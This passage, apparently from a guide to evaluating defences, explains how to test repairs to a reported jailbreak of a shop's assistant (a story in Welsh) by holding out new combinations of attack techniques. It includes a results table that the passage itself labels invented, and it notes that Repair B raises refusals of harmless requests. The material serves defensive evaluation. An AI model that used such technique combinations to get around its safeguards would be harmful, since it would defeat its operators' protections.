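For combined attacks, evaluators can hold back combinations as well as techniques. Suppose the reported attack on the shop's assistant was a story in Welsh. The supplier could train on Welsh with other changes, and on stories in other languages, but keep further pairings of these known techniques for the test. A second test set would include a technique that never appeared in training. Here are invented results for two possible repairs:

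| Test | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The reported attack succeeds | 30% | 0% | 2% |
| New pairings of known techniques succeed | 25% | 24% | 6% |
| Pairings with an unfamiliar technique succeed | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| The assistant refuses harmless requests in the same forms | 1% | 1% | 4% |

Repair A looks better if the supplier tests only the reported attack, but it has hardly changed anything else. Repair B generalises well to new pairings and partly to new techniques, but it makes the assistant refuse more harmless requests. Without the last row, the supplier couldn't rule out that Repair B had only trained the assistant to refuse requests because they were in Welsh.

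A held-out set of attacks also stops being an independent test once the supplier adjusts the repair to fix the failures it found, so the next test needs new attacks. Even a new set contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, so the supplier would still need testers who can adapt to the repaired system. It should keep the old attacks for later retests too, in case a change to the system reopens a weakness it had fixed.
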